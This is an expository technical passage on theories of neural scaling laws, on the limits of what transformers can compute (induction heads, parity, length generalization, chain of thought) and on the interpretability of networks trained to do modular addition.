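Scaling is different when the more plentiful resource grows. In this variance-limited regime, the exponent is 1 whatever the data. When a small network has far more examples than parameters, training on a finite sample randomly shifts its weights from those it would learn with unlimited examples. The average effect on the loss is proportional to the variance of this shift, which falls like 1/D, where D is the number of examples. Similarly, a very wide network with few examples approaches its infinite-width limit at a rate of one over the width.

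Bahri and colleagues confirmed the predicted exponent of 1 for several architectures, datasets and loss functions. They varied the amount of data using networks with about 1,000 parameters, and varied the width using training sets of about 100 examples. The theory gave this number without any measurements, which is rare for a theory of networks. However, the exponent describes only how quickly a network approaches a limit that its scarce resource has already set. A small network with a poor limiting function remains poor however many examples it gets. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train networks in practice.

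In that regime they also derive the exponents for networks with a fixed kernel. As in the explanation of spectral bias, the error splits into patterns with different eigenvalues. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), then D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D patterns. The rest add up to

Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ D^(−α)/α

Error falls with the number of parameters, N, by the same exponent as with the amount of data. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/d. One can therefore derive the same result from either the spectrum or the cells.

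On standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues found the relation between 4/α and d "less clear" than with artificial teachers. The data exponent stayed the same when they merged the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, into fewer, broader ones, but it changed strongly when they added noise to the images of CIFAR-10. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the labels. That result supports the idea of a data manifold but fits less well with Sharma and Kaplan's assumption that the network keeps only what the task requires, since telling animals from vehicles should require less than telling 100 categories apart.

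### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive power laws without any surface or cells. They assume that prediction draws on a very large number of separate skills and facts, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered list, and that a network has either learned a given one or not. They rank the quanta by how often they are useful and assume that the k-th is needed on a share of examples proportional to k^(−(1+α)). The excess loss of a network that has learned the first n quanta comes from the examples that need the others. By the same sum as for the eigenvalues, this loss is proportional to n^(−α).

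If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α. For data, suppose that a network needs to see τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·k^(−(1+α)) examples of the k-th skill, up to a constant. Setting this equal to τ shows that n grows like D^(1/(1+α)), so

α_N = α and α_D = α/(1 + α)

With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as many examples.

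On this account, a smooth curve is the average of many sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks with one hidden layer learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the overall loss fell approximately as the formulas predict. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether text has this structure, because the researchers built the skills and their frequencies into the data.

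For text, the researchers used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The loss of the six smallest models fell with an exponent of 0.083, and the researchers excluded a seventh that did not fit the line. If the theory is right, the frequencies of skills should fall with a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes. To find the skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients with respect to the weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

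That agreement is weak evidence. Allowing 0.2 either way, the measurement is compatible with any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take over 30 million times as many parameters if α is 0.04, and about five times as many if it is 0.44. Michaud and colleagues call the measurement quite imprecise. They also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, not at one. They can explain this if most predictions use several skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

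A sharper test is whether the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, as the theory predicts. Sharma and Kaplan noted in 2020 that the data exponent was slightly larger in almost all published measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit for language gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, the latter not far from the predicted 0.25. But Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula in 2024, using data extracted from one of the original plots, and obtained about 0.35 and 0.37. Which exponent is larger therefore depends on how the curve is fitted, so for now the test provides little evidence either way.

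*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the discrete-skills model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The model assumes that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so rare skills take very long to learn. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the two exponents are equal. Equal exponents seem closer to published results. But if skill frequencies fall exactly as one over the skill's rank, both models predict that larger networks do not improve at all, which is clearly wrong.

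*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that separated a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average hid, as the discrete-skills model implies. It also cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Frequency alone would not explain this order, so skills may also depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers have to discover the skills after training, and that what they find is often not something a person would recognise as a skill. This makes the discrete-skills model hard to use for forecasting. Michaud and colleagues suggested predicting when an ability will appear from how often it is useful in the training text, but that requires identifying the ability beforehand.

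The model is still useful for reasoning about scarce data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to training that repeats a limited collection of text. Repetition adds no new examples of rare skills, so at some point a larger network has nothing more to learn. How much a larger network helps therefore depends on the amount of distinct text.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

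*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the data exponent for language models from two decay rates in text. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit like n^(−γ), and the correlation between tokens n places apart falls like n^(−β). Both kinds of decay occur in artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, in which small units combine into larger ones.

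A training set of P tokens gives only an estimate of each correlation, with random errors of about P^(−1/2). A correlation smaller than this is lost in the noise. The greatest distance n* at which a network can learn to use earlier tokens is therefore where the two are equal:

(n*)^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the network makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, the excess loss is the uncertainty that more distant tokens would have removed, which is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Hence

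excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20%. The predicted exponent is 0.185, so halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94. The predicted exponent is 0.141, so halving the excess loss takes about 136 times as much text.

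Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes and found exponents compatible with both predictions, with an uncertainty of about 7% for TinyStories and 18% for WikiText. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide when the data is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ. The measured curves nearly did, which is less likely to happen by chance than a match in a single slope.

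The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it relies partly on measurements from trained models. The researchers could calculate β by counting tokens in the text, but long contexts are too varied to count, so they estimated γ from how loss changed with context length in the model trained on the most data. This keeps the theory's inputs separate from its prediction, which concerns how loss changes with the amount of data. Several architectures gave nearly the same γ. For WikiText, the researchers also had to choose between two values of β, because the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. They used the short-range value because the usable context in their experiments fell within that range.

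That context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Industrial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds there. The theory also requires the network to learn quickly within the usable context, so that the remaining error falls faster than the overall loss. They confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect shallow networks and fixed kernels to fail this condition, so on their account depth affects the exponent itself.

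### What each account predicts in advance

| Account | Measured separately | Exponent predicted | Fitted to the loss curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold (Sharma and Kaplan) | d, from a trained network's activations | Parameters: 4/d or more | Height and floor |
| Variance-limited regime (Bahri and colleagues) | Nothing | Data and width: 1 | Height and limiting loss |
| Discrete skills (Michaud and colleagues) | Frequencies of skills, so far only roughly | Parameters: α; data: α/(1 + α) | For language, α as well |
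| Statistics of text (Cagnetta and colleagues) | β from token counts, γ from trained models | Data: γ/(2β) | Height and floor |

For language, the only specific exponent that later measurements matched came from the statistics of text. It describes how error falls with more data, not more parameters, so it does not replace Sharma and Kaplan's formula. No account in the table predicts the constant c, which sets the height of the curve. The constant matters in practice because transformers and LSTMs, an older design, have similar exponents for language and differ mainly by a constant factor. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still lists predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

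Finding a power law does not by itself favour any of these explanations. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, who found power laws in networks trained on random walks, even though the data had no explicit power law. They also cite work from 2025 in which power laws arose because a network stored many features in overlapping form, even when the input features did not follow a power law. Both results count against the view that scaling laws must come from a power law in the frequencies of skills, though they do not rule it out for text.

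The explanations may also apply to different kinds of data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* models datasets with percolation theory, a branch of physics that studies how randomly connected points form clusters. In this model, the data form either one dominant low-dimensional surface or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The surface leads to the kind of scaling Sharma and Kaplan describe, and the clusters behave like discrete skills. The paper leaves quantitative predictions for language to future work.

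Measuring the intrinsic dimension of activations in the networks of Cagnetta and colleagues would allow a direct comparison with their data exponents. If the 4/d rule held for these exponents, the dimension would be about 22 for TinyStories and 28 for WikiText, only slightly above the range in which the nearest-neighbour method is reliable. Measured dimensions close to these values would suggest that the geometry of the activations and the statistics of the text reflect the same structure. If the dimensions were instead near 90, as in GPT-2 Small, only the manifold account's inequality would hold for language.

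## What transformers can and cannot compute cheaply

The derivation from the statistics of text assumes a network that makes good use of distant tokens. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so most theorems about the architecture concern what attention can do and how large it must be to do it.

### Attention

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attention head multiplies every embedding by learned matrices to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each token's key. It exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

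For example, let the query be (2, 0), and let three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) and the values 10, 20 and 30. The scores are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output is 15.8. If the query is five times as long, the weight on the first token rises above 0.99 and the output is 10.1, so the head nearly copies the first token's value. If the query is zero, the output is the plain average, 20.

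A layer adds the outputs of several heads to the embedding and then applies a feed-forward network, usually with one hidden layer, to each token separately. In most language models, the output at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The dot products don't depend on the tokens' positions, so designers usually supply the positions through a positional encoding.

### A lookup table for sequences

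Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a universal approximation theorem for transformers. It covers every continuous function that turns a sequence of n tokens, each a list of d numbers in a bounded region, into another sequence of the same shape. For any such function and any ε > 0, some transformer with a trainable positional encoding approximates the function with an average error of at most ε. Two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden neurons per layer are enough, whatever n and d are, but the number of layers has no limit.

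The construction has three stages:

1. Feed-forward layers round every number to a grid with spacing δ.

2. Attention layers give each token a code that depends on the whole sequence. The word "I" must get one code in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob".

3. Feed-forward layers look up each code and return the target's value for it.

The attention stage is the surprising one, because heads only compare tokens in pairs. It repeatedly shifts the tokens' values. Suppose two tokens hold one number each and δ = 0.25. Starting with the smaller number, the layers raise each in turn by 1/δ times the current gap between them. The pair (0.25, 0.75) becomes (2.25, 0.75) and then (2.25, 6.75), while (0.5, 0.75) ends as (1.5, 3.75). The six possible pairs of different grid values each end with a different largest number, which therefore identifies the pair. One more layer adds a multiple of that number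 to both tokens.

The lookup needs on the order of n·(1/δ)^(dn) layers. For ten tokens with one number each and δ = 0.1, that is about 100 billion layers, ignoring constants. BERT-base, a language model that Yun and colleagues used in their experiments, has 12 layers. Like the tents, the construction is a table of the target's values, and Yun and colleagues point out that no smaller construction can handle an arbitrary continuous target. They doubt that transformers of ordinary depth compute such codes exactly, though they cite preliminary evidence that a word's embedding varies with its context.

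The theorem doesn't explain the success of attention either, because any other component that produced such codes would work equally well. When Yun and colleagues replaced one or two of BERT-base's earliest attention layers with convolutions, the model improved slightly. Replacing more made it worse, so attention evidently contributes something this account of universality omits.

### Fetching distant tokens

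Wang and E (2024), in *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling*, get much smaller networks by assuming that the output depends on only a few earlier tokens. In the simplest case these always stand at the same distances T₁, …, T_M:

y_t = f(x_t, x_{t−T₁}, …, x_{t−T_M})

One layer is enough for such a target, even without the dot products. The score then comes only from the positional encoding, which subtracts an amount that grows with the distance z. If the amount is p·log z, the weight is proportional to z^(−p). Heads with p = 1, 2, 3, … produce the powers of 1/z, and combining them gives a polynomial in 1/z. A polynomial of high enough degree can be close to 1 at distance T and close to 0 at every other distance, so it picks out the token at distance T.

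The error has two parts. The feed-forward part is at most of order ‖f‖/√m, where m is the width and ‖f‖ is the Barron norm of f, as for any network with one hidden layer. With H heads, the attention part is at most of order

C_k·(T₁^1.01 + … + T_M^1.01)^(k+1) / H^k

for every whole number k, with a constant C_k that depends on k. At k = 1, moving a single relevant token from 100 places back to 1,000 multiplies the sufficient number of heads by about 100. If the encoding subtracts p·z instead of p·log z, the bound contains e^(0.01T) in place of T^1.01, and the same move multiplies the number by about 66 million. Since these are upper bounds, they do not prove that so many heads are necessary.

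In language, the distance to the relevant token usually depends on the words themselves. Wang and E therefore study targets in which the current token determines the position of the next relevant token, which in turn determines the position of the one after it. A chain of K such steps takes K + 1 layers in their construction, or K + 2 if the output also depends on tokens outside the chain. For one target of this kind, a single attention layer with dot products can reach any accuracy, while a single layer without them always has an error of at least 2/3. A substitute for the dot product that takes less computation also works.

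This gives each component a separate role. Feed-forward layers compute which positions to read and what function to apply to the tokens there, attention retrieves the tokens, and the positional encoding supplies the distances. Wang and E tested these roles on inputs of 1,000 numbers, each −1 or 1. When the target was the sum of three inputs, increasing the number of heads from 2 to 64 lowered the loss from 1.16 to below 0.000001, while widening the feed-forward layer hardly helped. When the target was a sum of 64 ReLU neurons applied to one input, increasing the number of hidden neurons from 8 to 512 lowered the loss from 0.49 to 0.002, while adding heads had no effect.

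The second result is weaker than it looks, because an input that is either −1 or 1 allows only two outputs, and two ReLU neurons can reproduce any two values. The extra width must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making training easier or by correcting for an imperfectly fetched token.

Wang and E also trained small language models on about a billion tokens of web text. With total parameter counts balanced, adding layers reduced the loss by 0.802 and adding heads reduced it by 0.136. Removing the dot products raised the loss by 0.034 with one layer, 0.112 with four and 0.280 with eight. The gap grows with depth, as one would expect if deeper models use chains of lookups, but these models were still early in training, with losses near 5.

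### One layer or two

The induction-head task is a lookup task on which researchers can compare theorems, training experiments and the insides of trained models. For each token, the model must find the token's most recent earlier occurrence and output the token that followed it. For example, after C A T C, the answer is A. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this in small trained transformers and named them induction heads.

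Two layers with one head each are enough to continue C A T C with A, the token that followed the earlier C. In the first layer, every token attends to the token just before it and copies its identity, so the A now stores the information "preceded by C". In the second layer, the final C uses its own identity as the query, attends to the token whose stored predecessor matches, and copies that token. As the number of tokens n grows, the number of heads and the embedding size can stay constant, and the number of bits of precision only needs to grow like log n.

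A single layer needs far more. In a three-page proof, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, show that h heads, embedding size m and p bits of precision must satisfy

h·m·p ≥ c·n

for some constant c. They imagine that Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob has a position i. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name the bit f_i. Since she doesn't know i, her message has to distinguish all 2^k possible strings, which takes at least k bits.

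A one-layer transformer that solves the task would let Alice get by with less. They write the sequence

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where Bob sets e_i to "?" and the other e's to 0. If Alice has 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob has position 3, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?. The last token's most recent earlier occurrence is in Bob's chosen position, so the correct output is f₃ = 0. At the last token, each head computes a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can work out the average over her own tokens and their total weight, which takes on the order of m·p bits per head, and Bob can combine these with his tokens. He then knows the transformer's output and hence the bit. Her message has about h·m·p bits, which must be at least about k, and k is (n − 1)/2.

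The argument fails with two layers. After the first layer, Alice's tokens contain information from Bob's, so she can no longer compute her share of the second layer's average alone.

The bound has little bearing on layers of realistic size. With 100 heads, an embedding size of 100 and 16-bit precision, h·m·p is 160,000, so the proof does not exclude such a layer on an input of 100,000 tokens. Training experiments give a stronger reason to believe that depth matters here. Sanford and colleagues cite Alberto Bietti and colleagues, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers.

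Elhage and colleagues reported that in small two-layer models without feed-forward layers, the second layer used the first layer's output mainly to form induction heads. The trained weights in these models resemble the construction in the proof, but nobody has shown this for the tents or the table of codes. The resemblance is only partial, because the theorem assumes exact answers and a trained head gives approximate ones. The proof also cannot explain why training on text produces these heads, because that depends on how often text repeats itself.

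Similar arguments cover other tasks. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that a single layer needs a width nearly proportional to the input size to decide whether a network of points is connected or to find a shortest path. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a similar limit for composing two functions, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports one for matching brackets. A newer result applies at ordinary sizes. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), one layer of k heads without a feed-forward network cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits or follow a chain of k + 1 induction lookups. All of these limits are for a single layer, and current language models have dozens.

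### Parity

Parity remains hard for deep transformers. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty to how many input bits affect the output. For a function that maps bits to −1 or 1, the average sensitivity is the number of bits whose reversal changes the output, averaged over all inputs. With 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for the majority function and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

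A head that gives n bits equal weight averages them, so each bit counts for only 1/n. Reversing one bit out of 1,000 moves the average by 0.002, but to compute parity, the output must move between −1 and 1, so later layers must magnify the change a thousandfold. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalization, which divides a token's numbers by their spread, so it magnifies small differences when the spread is tiny. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak used layer normalization to build a transformer that computes parity at every length, but they found that training did not produce it.

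Hahn and Rofin prove that every such solution is fragile. Let T be a transformer with outputs −1 and 1 whose embedding size is more than 12 times its number of layers. If one shifts all its weights slightly in a random direction, then on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least about

(average sensitivity of T)/n

up to a term that shrinks exponentially with the embedding size. For parity this is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. However small the shift, it ruins the solution once the inputs are long enough, because it disturbs the precise cancellation on which the magnification depends. For majority, the bound falls towards zero as n grows. If we picture the training error as a landscape over all settings of the weights, parity solutions lie at the bottom of very narrow pits.

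To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, using inputs of 4 to 30 bits and ten random starts each. They then added small random noise to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed, which is called sharpness. Sharpness grew steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for the other functions. During training on 25-bit parity, the error fell suddenly just as sharpness jumped. They discarded runs that failed to fit the function, so the results don't show how often training fails.

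Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers generalize. They trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and used the models' predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and new transformers trained on them ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape than those trained on the originals. This preference for low sensitivity is a counterpart of spectral bias for sequences of bits.

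The theorem describes the landscape, not the path training takes through it, and gives no figure for inputs of a particular length. It also assumes that every token can attend to later ones, which most language models don't allow. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a more concrete mechanism, based on evidence that trained transformers compute parity by a shortcut. The feed-forward layer memorizes whether each possible count of ones is odd or even. For 30 bits, its output must switch 30 times as the count rises from 0 to 30, forming a sawtooth. The paper argues that this is why functions involving products of more inputs need larger weights and a more sharply curved landscape. The shortcut would also explain why parity learned on short inputs fails on longer ones, since the memorized sawtooth ends at the largest count in the training data.

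### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which other tasks fail in this way. Their test is whether someone can write a program for the task in C-RASP, a small language designed to resemble what transformers do. A program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. In the version for transformers with positional encodings, it can also refer to positions a fixed distance back and to repeating patterns such as every second position.

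To check whether brackets match, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The brackets match if this count is zero and the two totals are equal at the end. The same program works for inputs of any length.

The guarantee applies to an idealized learner that, for each n, is given the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce these outputs exactly, it chooses one with nearly the smallest penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If some C-RASP program solves the task, then for all n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to length n. This is because the penalty keeps the number of candidate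 algorithms finite, and every wrong candidate gives an incorrect output at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose an error in every wrong candidate, only correct algorithms remain.

Huang and colleagues again use Alice and Bob to show that some tasks have no program. If Alice holds the first half of an input of 2N symbols, she can send Bob a message of order log N bits that lets him work out everything the transformer computes on the second half. Copying an arbitrary string would require a far longer message. The argument holds at any fixed depth because it assumes that the transformer uses positions only in the restricted ways that C-RASP allows.

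They trained transformers on eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on all 13 languages with programs but not on the other four. Results on the algorithmic problems also matched the predictions. The table gives examples, including some that earlier studies had tested.

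| Task | C-RASP program | Extends to longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Compare two counts | Yes |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Induction head | Yes |
| Deciding whether a string of a's has even length | Check whether the last position is even | Yes |
| Parity | None | No |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | None | No |
| Adding two long numbers | None | No |
| Deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b | None | No |

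This is an impressive record for a prediction made from the task alone. Older measures of difficulty do much worse because all of these tasks belong to the same standard class of circuit problems, so the class does not distinguish the easy tasks from the hard ones. LSTMs did well on all 17 languages, so the failures are due to the transformer, not the tasks. Still, 17 languages are a small sample, and the range of lengths was modest. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extends the range, training on lengths up to 200 and testing up to 500. Transformers stayed accurate on languages that have a program and got worse on the others as length increased.

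The framework also shows that the result on induction heads does not provide one solution for all input lengths. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows that C-RASP can retrieve the symbol that follows the first occurrence of a repeated symbol, but not the one that follows the last, which Sanford and colleagues' task requires. Their two-layer solution uses more bits of precision as the input grows, and the idealized learner's penalty counts those bits. A task can therefore need few computational resources at each length without having one solution that works for all lengths.

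*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know of, but lists several remaining problems. One is that the training length needed for the guarantee cannot be computed in general. Restricting C-RASP to finite precision makes it possible to bound this length, but the bound is exponential. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives an explicit length for another restricted set of programs. If the programs use K heads and their numbers never exceed T, training inputs of length about T^(O(K)) are enough for the paper's idealized learner, but this length is enormous for even moderate K.

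The framework is suggestive at best for current language models. The experiments used small transformers, each trained from scratch on one task, with either no positional encoding or one that stores a separate list of numbers for every position. Many language models instead use encodings based on relative distance, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. Language models' training text also contains short and long examples of thousands of tasks, so it is often unclear which lengths are longer than those seen in training.

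### Writing out the steps

In a single pass, the number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps can follow one another, however long the input is. But current language models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input, so the next pass can build on it.

To compute the parity of the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write the running parity after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one more bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded at any input length. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way, the sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. This supports the conjecture of Danhofer and colleagues that worked steps make a task easier by splitting it into parts with few inputs.

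*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without written steps, transformers of fixed depth and fixed precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. Parity is not in this class. With T written steps, and an embedding size that grows like log n, such transformers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. One can picture each written token as the output of one gate, with attention fetching the gate's inputs from earlier tokens and the feed-forward layer combining them. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, especially for transformers with few layers.

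*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that, for an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little to what a transformer can compute, while a number proportional to n adds considerably more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, these are about ten and about a thousand written tokens. The limits on a single pass therefore still apply to a language model that must answer at once, but a model that may write first can get past them by writing enough tokens.

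Writing out the steps does not remove the problem of longer inputs, though. Hahn and Rofin trained a separate network for each length, so their result does not show that a network trained on short strings can continue the running parity on long ones. If the model writes all the running parities after the full string, it must find the right bit at every step. The running parities contain as much information as the bits themselves, so this is as hard as copying a string with repeated symbols, and by the argument with Alice and Bob, no C-RASP program can do it. Numbering the bits would make every symbol distinct, but the model would then need new symbols for longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an extension, C*-RASP, whose guarantee allows the set of symbols to grow. The guarantee assumes an idealized learner, so ordinary training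 may not find the solution.

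## A network that adds by numerical integration

Theorems about transformers usually describe what some choice of weights could compute. For one small task, modular addition, researchers have instead started from trained weights and worked out what the network does with them. Given two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. On a clock, where p = 12, 10 + 3 gives 1. The networks are mostly single-layer transformers, which score every candidate answer c and output the one with the highest score. It is easy to check that a trained network is right, because there are only p² possible inputs, but much harder to find out how it gets the answer.

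### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the possible pairs. It grokked, getting new pairs right long after it had fitted the training pairs. In the trained network, the embeddings place the numbers around circles. Let j be a whole number, the circle's frequency, and let k = 2πj/p. The embedding of a contains cos ka and sin ka, which give the position of a clock hand that has turned through the angle k a total of a times. Attention and the feed-forward layer then combine the two hands:

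cos k(a+b) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb

sin k(a+b) = sin ka · cos kb + cos ka · sin kb

The output weights turn these into the score cos k(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the right answer. Subtracting p from a+b changes the angle k(a+b) by j full turns, which leaves the score the same, so the network never has to compute a remainder.

One circle is not enough in practice. With p = 59, a single circle gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.994. Adding the scores for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 gives the right answer 4 and every wrong answer less than 1.9, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is far from it on another. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores, and replacing the real scores with this sum reduced the loss on new pairs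 fivefold. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the others helped slightly.

This "clock" algorithm needs products such as cos ka · cos kb. Attention can form them, because it multiplies one token's values by weights that depend on another token. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention weights at a constant and trained networks with p = 59. The feed-forward layer then receives little more than the average of the two embeddings:

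½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a−b)/2) · (cos s, sin s), where s = k(a+b)/2

The average points along half the required angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. To find the sum, the feed-forward layer has to double this angle. Zhong and colleagues call the method the pizza algorithm, since the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the average. Its score is

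|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos k(a+b−c)

With a trained network's embeddings reduced to one circle, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method as attention was gradually restored, and wider networks switched later.

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the disc. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although the two pairs have different sums.

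Neither study fully explained the feed-forward layer. Nanda and colleagues showed that its output contains cos k(a+b) and sin k(a+b), and that products of pairs of waves describe most of its neurons well. Zhong and colleagues noted that |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t, so a few ReLU neurons can roughly double an angle. But the trained layers they examined were more complicated. In one network, 44 neurons with irregular weights acted on a single circle. Zhong and colleagues plotted the sum of these neurons' contributions and found it close to 8 cos(2t + 2). This shows that the layer doubles the angle, but it doesn't explain why 44 irregular neurons add up to a clean wave.

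### One rectangle per neuron

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered that question for networks with p = 59, constant attention and 512 feed-forward neurons. They studied one network closely and compared it with 150 others that started from different random weights. The main network used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

The network's neurons were more regular than they looked. For most of them, a single frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the input and over 98% in the output weights. Each neuron's input wave is shifted by an angle φ, its phase, and its output weights form a wave with its own phase. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). The input phases were spread around the whole circle.

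Apart from its size, then, neuron i contributes to the score of c the amount

ReLU( cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(s + φ_i) ) · cos(kc + 2φ_i)

The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron with this frequency. Suppose for now that it is positive, so that it can move outside the ReLU. With many neurons whose phases cover the circle, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral over φ, and Yip and colleagues found its exact value:

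∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos k(a+b−c)

where φ runs over one full turn. To derive this, measure angles from the peak of the neuron's wave by setting θ = s + φ. Since 2s = k(a+b), the second factor becomes

cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)) = cos 2θ · cos k(a+b−c) + sin 2θ · sin k(a+b−c)

The function ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. The factor cos k(a+b−c) does not depend on θ and can move outside the integral. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere, which leaves

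∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos 3θ) dθ = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3

with θ running from −π/2 to π/2. If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU lets through the other half of the wave. That is the same as adding half a turn to every φ, and since the output wave contains 2φ, it goes through a full turn and does not change. The integral is therefore the same, and multiplying it by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| gives the pizza score.

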